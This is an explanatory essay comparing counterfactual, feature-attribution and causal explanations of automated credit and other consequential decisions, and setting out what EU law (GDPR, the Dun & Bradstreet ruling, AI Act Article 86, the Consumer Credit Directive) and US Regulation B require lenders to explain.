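# Which Standard of Causal Explanation Regulators Should Demand for Consequential AI Decisions

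## The decision, the person and three kinds of explanation

Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies use automated systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a policy or a benefit. Such a system uses data about a person to compute a score or prediction, then passes the result to a fixed rule or to an official who acts on it. The decision is consequential if it materially affects someone's access to credit, work, housing, insurance, care, education or public benefits. In the European Union and the United States, the law often entitles the person to an explanation but rarely specifies what kind.

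Regulators could demand three main kinds of explanation. A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have produced a different outcome. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output, relative to some reference. A causal model describes how things produce one another, either in the applicant's life (how a pay rise affects savings, for instance) or inside the system. These explain different things, though a person who receives any one of them after a refusal will probably take it as "the reason". Knowing what happens between the application and the refusal letter helps to show what each one explains.

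### From the data to the notice

Consumer credit is a good example of the sequence because bank supervisors have written it down. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) is a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC's) manual for bank examiners. Its text dates from March 2007, but the order of the steps is the same whatever kind of model computes the score. The lender starts with data from the application form and a credit bureau. In the simplest kind of scoring, it adds up points for items such as income, length of employment and time at the current address.

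The resulting score only ranks applicants by risk. To make decisions, the lender sets a cut-off score and refuses applicants who fall below it. It chooses the cut-off by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the losses from the extra bad loans. Some lenders also have staff review applications that score within a certain band. Staff can override the cut-off in either direction, and the FDIC points out that when they do, they bring in information that the scoring system does not consider. The applicant gets a notice only after these steps.

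Take an invented lender that looks at two facts about each applicant, income and savings, both in thousands of euros. It follows Rule A:

score = income + 2 × savings, with approval at 60

An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 5 scores 50 and is refused. Applicants who just pass have an average income of 45 and average savings of 8, compared with 52 and 9 for all applicants. Another lender follows Rule B, which approves only applicants with an income of at least 50 and savings of at least 10, so more of one cannot make up for too little of the other. The same applicant also fails Rule B.

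If the first lender explains only the score, it can account for all 50 points and still leave the refusal unexplained, since 50 would have been enough with a cut-off of 45. The explanation leaves out the business judgment about how much loss to tolerate. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, make the general point that explaining a model's prediction and explaining the system's decision are different tasks. A lender might consider the interest rate along with the estimated probability of default, and lend to a fairly risky applicant because the rate makes the loan worthwhile. An input can then shift the probability a good deal without changing the decision. When a human reviewer is involved, the model's output may explain only a small part of the decision.

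Problems can also arise before the model runs. The FDIC describes banks that do not report their customers' credit limits to the bureau. The scoring model may then use the customer's highest past balance in place of the limit. This makes the customer appear to be using more of the available credit, and the score may fall. An explanation of the model would correctly list high credit use as a reason, but it would not show that the limit was missing.

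*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) quotes Article 86 of the EU's AI Act as covering "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" as well as the main elements of the decision. That wording seems to include the procedure around the model as well as the model itself.

### Two causal questions

Why a system gave a particular output is a question about software and office procedure, while what would happen if the applicant changed something is a question about that person's job, bank account and household. Both questions are causal, and an answer to one can very easily be mistaken for an answer to the other.

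The question about the system is the easier of the two. Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe that anyone with access can change an input, run the system again and see whether the decision changes. The result holds for the system but may not hold for anything outside it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of somebody who trusts a person more because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief but is no evidence that the person deserves trust. Similarly, an input can explain a credit model's decision without affecting whether the applicant repays. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that standard machine-learning models rely only on associations, so they often cannot be interpreted causally.

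Feature attributions raise the same problem. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts describing a particular trained model with describing the process that generated the data. A biologist looking for the genes behind a disease cares about the process and uses any one model only as a means of understanding it. An applicant who wants to know why a lender refused them is interested in the model the lender used, at least at first.

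The applicant's interest shifts when the question becomes what to do next. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a person with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, whom a lender refuses under a rule that adds the salary to five times the balance and requires $225,000. If only the salary changes, it has to reach $100,000. But if this person saves 30 percent of any income, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is just enough to qualify. Although the $100,000 figure follows correctly from the rule, it is bad advice because it would have the person seek a raise two and a half times as large as necessary.

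The opposite error is also possible. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a lender that considers both income and length of employment. An applicant who is told to earn more and moves to a better-paid job resets their length of employment, and may be rejected again despite the higher income.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has given the standard account of how causal questions differ. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) arranges them on three levels, and Pearl's central claim is that information from a lower level cannot answer a question on a higher one. Association, written P(y | x), concerns what we can learn about one thing from seeing another. Sales records, for example, are enough to show that a customer who buys toothpaste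 is more likely to buy floss. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), concerns what happens when somebody sets x to a value. A shop cannot predict from sales records alone what will happen if it doubles its price, because customers may not react as they did when the price rose in other circumstances. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a single case if something had been different, such as what Joe would earn if he had finished college, given that he has two years of college and his present salary. Even a controlled experiment cannot settle that, because nobody can treat a patient with a drug and also observe the same patient over the same period without it. Courts ask counterfactual questions when they ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's act.

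A refused applicant who asks "would I have got the loan if...?" is asking a third-level question. If the lender used a fixed rule such as Rule A, the question is still easy to answer, because the lender can run the application again with one figure changed. But nobody can rerun the applicant's last two years, or the moment when a reviewer read the file.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, which blurs the line between the second and third levels of Pearl's scheme. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) reports this objection and Pearl's reply that the levels differ strongly in one technical sense, and gives separate reasons to doubt where he draws the boundary. The dispute matters little for explaining decisions, because the step that misleads applicants is the one from association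 to intervention, which Maudlin's objection does not affect.

Pearl's levels classify questions, and the philosopher James Woodward offers an account of what counts as an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* summarises it. On this view, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E, where an intervention is a manipulation that affects E only through C. An explanation of an outcome gives a true generalisation of this kind and the actual starting values, so that one can work out how the outcome would have differed had those values been different. The account excludes irrelevant reasons. For example, taking birth control pills does not explain why a man does not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. The account also allows generalisations that hold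 only within limits, such as the law for a spring, which fails if someone stretches the spring too far.

One criticism is that if answering more what-if questions makes an explanation better, the most detailed explanation would always seem to be the best. For a large model, that would be a complete list of its parameters. Woodward has responded to this criticism, but anyone writing to a refused applicant needs a further standard regardless.

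### What the explanation is for

In the running example, a counterfactual explanation would name an income or an amount of savings at which the lender would have approved the applicant. A feature attribution would divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of a reference group, such as all applicants or those who just pass, into a part for income and a part for savings. A causal model would be either a structural causal model, which gives equations for how the applicant's income and savings affect each other, or a mechanistic explanation, which traces the internal steps from the two figures to the refusal and tests them by intervening on them. Rule A is simple enough that the lender could also just print it. It is an interpretable model, meaning that its own formula serves as the explanation. For models that nobody can read this way, lenders compute an explanation afterward,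 called a post-hoc explanation.

Which kind of explanation is useful depends on its purpose. Wachter and colleagues propose three aims from the applicant's perspective: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a different result. The last aim, recourse, is the only one concerned mainly with the future. Correcting an error should be treated as a separate aim, since an applicant whose savings the bank has recorded wrongly needs to see the recorded figure, not advice on saving. An explanation may also expose discrimination. In Górski's example, a person discovers that a model penalises age and can use that in later legal proceedings. Other explanations are for an authority that audits the lender and has time and expertise that applicants lack.

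An explanation that serves one of these purposes may not serve another. Barocas and colleagues compare counterfactuals with the principal reasons, or main factors behind a refusal, that US credit law requires lenders to state. One way to find principal reasons is to look for the features on which the applicant falls furthest below the average, which tends to identify serious deficiencies. A counterfactual identifies the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. An applicant who receives only a counterfactual may get useful advice but never learn what counted most against them, which makes the refusal hard to contest.

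Górski doubts that technical explanations can serve this purpose at all. He argues that an account of how a model reached its result belongs to the process of discovery, while the person needs a justification in terms of legal and social norms. This seems right as a warning about contesting decisions, because a person who learns that "savings counted for most of the gap" still doesn't know whether the lender was entitled to count savings that way. But a justification is also worth little if its reasons played no part in the decision, and checking whether they did requires a technical account.

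### Three ways to judge it

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes how the decision was produced. Intelligibility is the degree to which its recipient can understand and use it. An explanation can easily have one without the other. The third criterion is the risk of misleading. An explanation is misleading if it leads its reader to a false conclusion, even if every statement in it is true. There is evidence that even a faithful and intelligible explanation can mislead.

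A complete record of a large model's internal state would be fully faithful, but an applicant who received it would learn nothing from it. Wachter and colleagues point out that this state can consist of millions of interconnected variables, which are extremely hard to convey to a layperson in a form they can reason with.

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) presents the reverse case. Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote a set of rules for bail decisions that used race and gender, then a second, equally readable set that imitated the first set's outputs but replaced race and gender with features such as earlier jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the system when shown the imitation than when shown the real rules. The imitation works because inputs correlate, so different features can yield the same outputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove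 that an explanation can match a system's outputs perfectly and still mislead in this way. Agreement with the outputs, which much of the technical literature calls fidelity, is therefore a weaker property than faithfulness.

The evidence on explanations that are both faithful and intelligible comes from *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023). The study showed 200 people explanations of two transparent models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, so that misunderstandings could not result from a distorted account of the model. Participants judged some statements that the explanation supported and others that it gave no information about. They understood feature importance and pictures of the decision boundary best, but they also drew conclusions that the explanation did not contain most often from these formats. People who over-interpreted an explanation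 tended to be more confident than those who saw its limits.

Counterfactuals were harder to understand in this study but misled fewer people. They can still mislead, because a reader may assume that the feature that would have to change is the one that mattered most. If the lender mentions only savings, an applicant could easily conclude that their income was fine. The participants judged prepared statements online and had no loan of their own at stake, so the study does not show how often real applicants make such mistakes.

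## What European law requires

Three European laws matter most to an applicant refused by an automated decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, the AI Act governs AI systems according to the risks they pose, and the Consumer Credit Directive governs most consumer loans other than mortgages. Each describes the required explanation in ordinary words. No European duty to explain an automated decision mentions counterfactuals, feature attributions or causal models, so it is a matter of interpretation which kind of explanation would satisfy each law.

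### The GDPR's wording

The GDPR places the duty to inform on the controller, the company or public body that decides why and how to use the data. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide certain information when it obtains someone's data, and Article 15 lets the person ask for it later. Under all three articles, a controller that makes automated decisions must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing.

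Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list an explanation among these safeguards. Only recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

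Scholars soon disagreed about what this arrangement required. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gave no right to an explanation of a particular decision, because recitals are not binding and a controller could describe a system's "logic" in general terms before making any decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. Under the first view, a lender using Rule A would have to describe how it weighs income and savings. Under the second, it would probably also have to explain how this applicant scored 50 and why that was too low.

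### When a score is itself a decision

Often one company computes the score and another refuses the application. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a bank turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. If that were right, only the bank would owe an explanation, but the agency would hold the information needed to give it.

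The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on the meaning of EU law, closed this gap in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the other company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion that Austria's social affairs ministry published, describe this as a marked tightening of Article 22. Before the ruling, many lawyers thought the article did not apply if a human was involved in a way that ensured a review of each case, even though that human might simply trust the machine.

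The ruling places the duty on the party that has the model, which may not know the rest of the procedure. Suppose an agency computes the Rule A score for a bank. The agency can explain why the applicant scored 50, but unless the bank has shared its cut-off, it cannot say that 60 would have been enough. If a bank employee really weighs the score against other information, the score may not count as a decision.

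### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the academic dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more.

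The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" when computing her score. In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this did not allow her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing more since. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which had to work out exactly what the agency was required to tell her.

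That court saw clear signs that the agency's information was also false. The score CK received showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. "Equal weighting" resembles a feature attribution, since it describes how much each input counted. It was short and easy to understand, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that led to the refusal.

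An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed a much fuller explanation. The agency would disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It would also list the scores that the same rule had produced for other people in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. In effect, this would have treated the agency's system as an interpretable model.

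The Court of Justice held, without adopting the expert's list, that CK can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data in order to obtain the result. It called this "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for her.

The Court reached this interpretation partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in Dutch and Portuguese, relevance in Romanian and importance in Spanish and Polish, while the English and German words can refer to intelligibility as well as value. The Court treated these senses as complementary, so the information has to meet all of them. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". The Court also considered the provision's purpose, since people can hardly express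 a view on a decision or contest it, as Article 22 allows, if they do not understand the reasons for it.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The Court also requires it to be intelligible, because under Article 12 of the GDPR information must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. It therefore rejected both "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" and a detailed description of every step, since neither would be concise and intelligible enough, even if accurate. The Court added that a system's complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining it.

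These demands are easy to reconcile for a simple rule. The Court objected to complex formulas, so a lender could probably comply by printing Rule A with the applicant's figures and the cut-off. A lender with a large model that nobody can read has a harder task, because its explanation must be short but still true of the procedure. A post-hoc explanation that only imitates the model's outputs seems risky, because the Court said that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used. The imitation rules in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment would fail this requirement, since they left out race and gender.

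A bare list of inputs would not be enough either. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that people must be able to understand which data the controller used and how it used them. The English text of the judgment mentions only which data at that point, but its reference to procedure and principles implies that people must also be able to understand how the data were used. In CK's case, the Court of Justice said the agency would have to explain any difference between the result it had communicated and the result of the actual profiling.

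Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services. It warned that a general description of the procedures and principles behind credit scoring will probably not be enough, and that the answer must concern the individual's own case. It added that it can fine companies that fail to provide the information.

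### Does the judgment require counterfactuals?

One paragraph of the judgment sounds very much like a description of a counterfactual explanation. The Court of Justice wrote that, for profiling such as CK's, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result.

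The passage permits counterfactuals but does not require them. "Could" leaves the matter to the national court, and "inter alia" implies that other forms of explanation might also suffice. The press release is no stronger, stating that such information "could in particular be appropriate". The Datenschutzbehörde likewise presents it as something controllers could also provide.

It is less clear whether a counterfactual would be sufficient by itself. The Court said that a counterfactual could be transparent and intelligible enough, but the explanation still has to convey the procedure and principles. Suppose the lender tells our applicant, who has an income of 40 and savings of 5, that it would have approved an income of 50 with savings of 10. This is true under both Rule A, where those figures score 70, and Rule B, where they are the minimums. The applicant therefore cannot tell whether more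 savings would have made up for a low income, which is the main difference between the rules. A second counterfactual, that savings of 10 would have been enough without any change in income, would show that the lender is not using Rule B.

The wording also covers more than counterfactuals. A counterfactual explanation names a change that reverses the outcome, but "the extent to which" suggests a matter of degree. The judgment's example of a result is a credit profile, so a different result could be a different score rather than a different decision. On that reading, a lender might comply by saying that each extra thousand euros of savings adds two points to the score. This is closer to a feature attribution, though it needs no reference group.

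On either reading, only the data vary, so the controller does not need a causal model of how a pay rise would affect CK's savings. This fits the purpose the Court gave for the right, which is mainly to let people express their view and contest the decision, and does not include recourse. The Court's example is therefore slightly odd because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, a counterfactual is often better at showing people what to change than what to challenge.

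The Vienna court had asked whether the controller must at least tell CK how each input variable influenced her rating, which is the information a feature attribution provides. The Court of Justice likewise neither made this a minimum requirement nor ruled it out, so a controller may use a feature attribution if it is intelligible and accurately describes the procedure.

### Trade secrets and the problem of checking

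Many scoring companies regard their models as trade secrets. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because access and secrecy must be weighed against each other case by case. A controller that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. The same applies if the explanation contains other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

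Trade secrecy can therefore narrow an explanation, but a company cannot use it to refuse one altogether. The Court relied on recital 63 of the GDPR, which says that protecting trade secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information. Because the Court does not require the full formula, a company can often give a short explanation without revealing much that is secret.

The judgment gives the person less help with checking whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be extensive enough for CK to determine whether the decision was really based on it. The Court of Justice did not give her a way to determine this. It pointed out that Article 15 separately entitles her to see and verify her data, but accurate data can still go through a procedure other than the one described. CK had reason to be suspicious because she had been refused despite a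 very good score. If the agency had given her an equally false account of a poor score, she would probably have had no way to notice.

An authority is better placed to check whether an explanation is faithful, because the GDPR empowers it to obtain all the information it needs from the controller and binds its staff to professional secrecy. It could enforce the requirement of faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the system, although the court did not specify how closely the two must match or how to measure the match.

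Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's note from after July 2026, describes the GDPR amendments as still under negotiation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the consultancy usd, predicts an agreement in the first half of 2027. Until any amendment takes effect, the present wording and the Court's reading of it apply.

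### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act is mainly a product safety law that sets requirements for the providers that develop AI systems and the deployers that use them. Article 86 is unusual because it gives a right to the person affected. Wendehorst and Dorffner call it the act's only individual right in the strict sense. The European Parliament added it in 2023, and neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's version had anything similar.

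The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the act. The list includes systems for recruiting and managing workers, admitting and assessing students, deciding on public benefits, evaluating creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. It does not include car insurance, for example, or tenant screening as such. Under Recital 12 of the act, systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people do not count as AI, so if our lender's staff wrote Rule A by hand, Article 86 would not apply to it, though the GDPR still would.

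Article 86 and recital 171 differ on how much a decision must depend on the system. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output", while the recital says that the decision should be based mainly on it. Wendehorst and Dorffner favour a broad reading, under which any use that can by its nature materially influence the result is enough. They reason that lawmakers must have meant Article 86 to add something to Article 22 of the GDPR. This is plausible, since Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", but the recital gives a lender some basis for arguing that a score was only one consideration among several.

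A related dispute concerns Article 6 of the act, which removes a system from the high-risk category if, among other things, it does not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner think this exemption can also remove the right to an explanation, but only if the system already qualified when the provider supplied it. A deployer should not be able to escape the duty to explain by claiming that it used a high-risk system in a harmless way, since it could then do so whenever it liked.

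The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If so, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things. One is "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". The lender would have to say whether the score alone determined the decision, whether a member of staff could override it, and probably where the cut-off lay. A counterfactual or attribution computed from the model alone cannot show any of this. At its most demanding, the duty raises the causal question of whether the reviewer would have decided differently without the score. Nobody can rerun that decision, so an applicant can probably expect, at most, a description of what the reviewer saw and was free to do.

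The other is "the main elements of the decision taken". A short list of the factors that counted most would fit this wording. The list could come from a feature attribution, though nothing requires the deployer to give numbers. A counterfactual fits less well. If the lender says only that savings of 10 would have led to approval, it omits the applicant's income, which was also below average and seems to be a main element. The elements may also include facts the model did not use, such as something a reviewer found in the file.

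According to recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Like the GDPR, the recital emphasizes contesting the decision rather than learning how to succeed next time.

Under Article 86(3), the right to an explanation applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for a separate right, because Article 22 of the GDPR now covers many scores that a human passes along. But the two rights only partly overlap. In a case like CK's, the GDPR requires an explanation from the agency that computed the score, while Article 86 requires one from the company that used it. That company is more likely to know the cut-off and what its staff did.

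Two other articles are meant to make this workable. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that help them do so. A lender that buys its scoring model may depend on these instructions for anything it tells an applicant. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Without that notice, many would not know there was a system to ask about.

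### Whether Article 86 applies yet

In July 2026 the European Union adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus as Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Under the amended Article 113, the AI Act still generally applies from 2 August 2026, but Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 26, apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Commission's consolidated text shows no amendment to it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Its own starting date is therefore still 2 August 2026.

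Published summaries tend to obscure this. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's note, precisely describes the delay as concerning Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, refers more loosely to the rules for Annex III systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* refers to the requirements for them. A reader could take either phrase to include Article 86, although neither document mentions it. Before the amendment, Stanciu's *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (2025) gave Article 86's starting date as 2 August 2026, which the text of Article 113 still implies.

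The right may not be usable from its starting date, however, because Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list itself already applies.

Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before Chapter III began to apply, the regulation applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows that "operator" includes deployers and that the cut-off, previously 2 August 2026, is now the start of Chapter III. Any scoring system that a private lender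 uses today will have been in service before that date, which falls in December 2027. Read literally, Article 111(2) exempts the lender from the whole regulation, including Article 86, unless the design changes significantly from then on. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The exemption is arguably narrower. Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation explains that it lets providers keep selling the same type and model without new certification, which has little to do with an applicant's right to ask a lender for reasons. The phrase "date of application of Chapter III" is also imprecise, since parts of that chapter began to apply at different times. But Article 111(2) uses the terms "this Regulation" and "operators", and for that reading a court would have to interpret both more narrowly than they are written.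 Most likely, Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but an applicant would struggle to enforce it against a private lender or employer before December 2027. Even if the applicant succeeded, the lender could not yet rely on Article 13 to get the necessary information from its provider.

### Consumer credit

Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which has applied since 20 November 2026, sets a more specific duty for consumer loans. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, including a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the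 lender refuses the loan, it must tell the consumer so without delay and, where relevant, disclose that the assessment was based on automated processing.

This duty avoids some of the difficulties in the other two laws. The assessment only has to involve automated processing, so nobody has to show that the decision was solely automated or that the lender drew strongly on a score. The duty also falls on the lender, who knows the cut-off and whether anyone reviewed the file. The explanation has to cover how the processing affected the decision, so explaining the score alone would not be enough. Under Rule A, the lender would need to explain how income and savings produced 50 points and that it refuses applicants below 60. It could add a counterfactual, but the directive's wording does not require one. The emphasis on review again suggests that the explanation should help the consumer find something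 to challenge.

Because this is a directive, member states have to turn it into national law. The deadline was 20 November 2025. A consumer in a dispute with a private lender generally has to rely on the national version, whose wording may differ between countries. For instance, Wendehorst and Dorffner list an Austrian consumer credit act of 2026 among the laws that determine whether a credit check is lawful.

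The directive also makes Article 86 less important for borrowers, because the AI Act's right to an explanation does not apply to the extent that Article 18 already gives them the same right. Article 86 will probably matter more to people turned down by an employer, a benefits office or a life insurer, particularly where a human made the final decision and the GDPR's right therefore may not apply.

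## What American credit law requires

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending. In 1976, long before lenders used machine learning, Congress amended the act to make them give reasons for refusing credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the amendment's legislative history, which lists things a refused applicant could usefully learn: a short residence in the area, a recent change of job, or over-extended finances. Congress apparently wanted applicants to learn from a refusal as well as be able to challenge it.

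The duty is also easier to trigger than its European counterparts. It applies when a lender refuses credit or worsens the terms, whether a person or a machine decided, so nobody has to show that a score determined the outcome.

### Principal reasons

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, its adverse action notice must either give the reasons or explain the right to ask for them. Section 1002.9 requires the reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal reason or reasons for the refusal. A lender may not just cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. Under Rule A, then, the lender has to name income, savings or both as the reason, rather than just tell our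 applicant that 50 points were too few.

Most of the practical guidance is in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on that section. The Federal Reserve notes that complying with the commentary in good faith protects a lender under the act, so lenders have a strong incentive to follow it.

The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB says in its commentary that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary also forbids lenders to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A lender can easily follow both provisions with Rule A, which has only two factors. But if a model has several hundred inputs and each lowered the applicant's score a little, four reasons may cover only a small part of the shortfall. The commentary does not define when a factor stops being principal.

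The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. This is a fairly strict requirement of faithfulness about which factors counted. If the system scored the age of the applicant's car, the lender has to name that factor, even though the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

The commentary requires much less detail about how a factor counted. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The examples in the legislative history did show in which direction a factor counted against the applicant. Most people will guess the direction correctly for length of residence, but if the factor is a car's age, it is less obvious whether the lender thought the car too old or too new. Our lender could also send the same accurate notice,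 "income; savings", under both Rule A and Rule B, so the applicant could not tell which rule the lender had used.

The CFPB is more careful about the procedure around the score. When a lender combines a score with human judgment, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring but a reviewer refuses them, the lender must give the factors that the reviewer considered. Suppose the Rule A lender sends every score between 45 and 60 to a reviewer, who refuses our applicant partly because of a recent change of job. The reasons must then come from both stages. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose it. Each of Rule B's two minimums works this way, so a lender using Rule B would have to name both income and savings.

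### Two permitted ways to choose the reasons

The commentary describes two methods that a lender using a scoring system can use to identify the principal reasons for its decision. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average become the principal reasons. The first method uses the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, and the second uses the average among all applicants.

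The table applies both methods to our applicant under Rule A, with the averages given earlier converted into points.

| | Income points | Savings points | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 40 | 10 | |
| Average of those who just pass | 45 | 16 | |
| Shortfall, first method | 5 | 6 | Savings |
| Average of all applicants | 52 | 18 | |
| Shortfall, second method | 12 | 8 | Income |

The applicant is short mainly of savings when compared with people who barely got the loan, but mainly of income when compared with everyone who applied. The applicant and the rule are the same in both cases, and both answers are correct and comply with Regulation B. But someone who reads that income was the main reason has no way of knowing that the lender compared them with anyone, let alone with whom.

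The choice of reference group does little harm when there are two factors, because the lender can list both. With twenty factors, the lender will probably list only four, and the choice of reference group determines which factors the applicant isn't told about.

It also matters when the lender calculates the averages, since the CFPB allows this either while developing the system or while using it. Suppose applicants' average income was only 47 when our lender built its system. The second method would then give shortfalls of 7 for income and 8 for savings, so savings would rank first under both methods.

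Lenders may use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method. This standard is lenient because the CFPB does not define "substantially similar", and a third method's results need to resemble those of only one of the two methods, which can disagree. But for a simple points system, an examiner who has the points and the averages can recompute the reasons and check them against the notice, which is more than any of the European duties currently offers.

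Both methods are feature attributions, although the lender reports only the names of the factors and not the numbers. They assume that each factor has separate points. Rule B has no points, and in a large machine-learning model the effect of one input usually depends on the others. A lender with such a model has to compute a substitute, often Shapley values, and the commentary has no instructions for doing so. Neither method shows what would have changed the outcome. Our applicant needed 10 more points from any source, but that figure isn't in either set of shortfalls.

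### The factors behind the credit score

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relies on information from a credit bureau to disclose that it did so. If the lender used a credit score, it must also give the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries about the applicant is one of them. The lender must list these factors in order of their effect on the score, whereas Regulation B lets lenders list principal reasons in any order.

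The CFPB does not let lenders substitute the key factors behind a credit score for the principal reasons behind a decision, or the reverse. Suppose a lender gives some weight to a bureau score that high card balances have lowered, but refuses an applicant mainly because of low savings. It would list low savings as the principal reason and card balances as a key factor in the score. Both statements are true, but an applicant who reads them as one list may well pay off the cards first, using the savings that the lender wanted to see.

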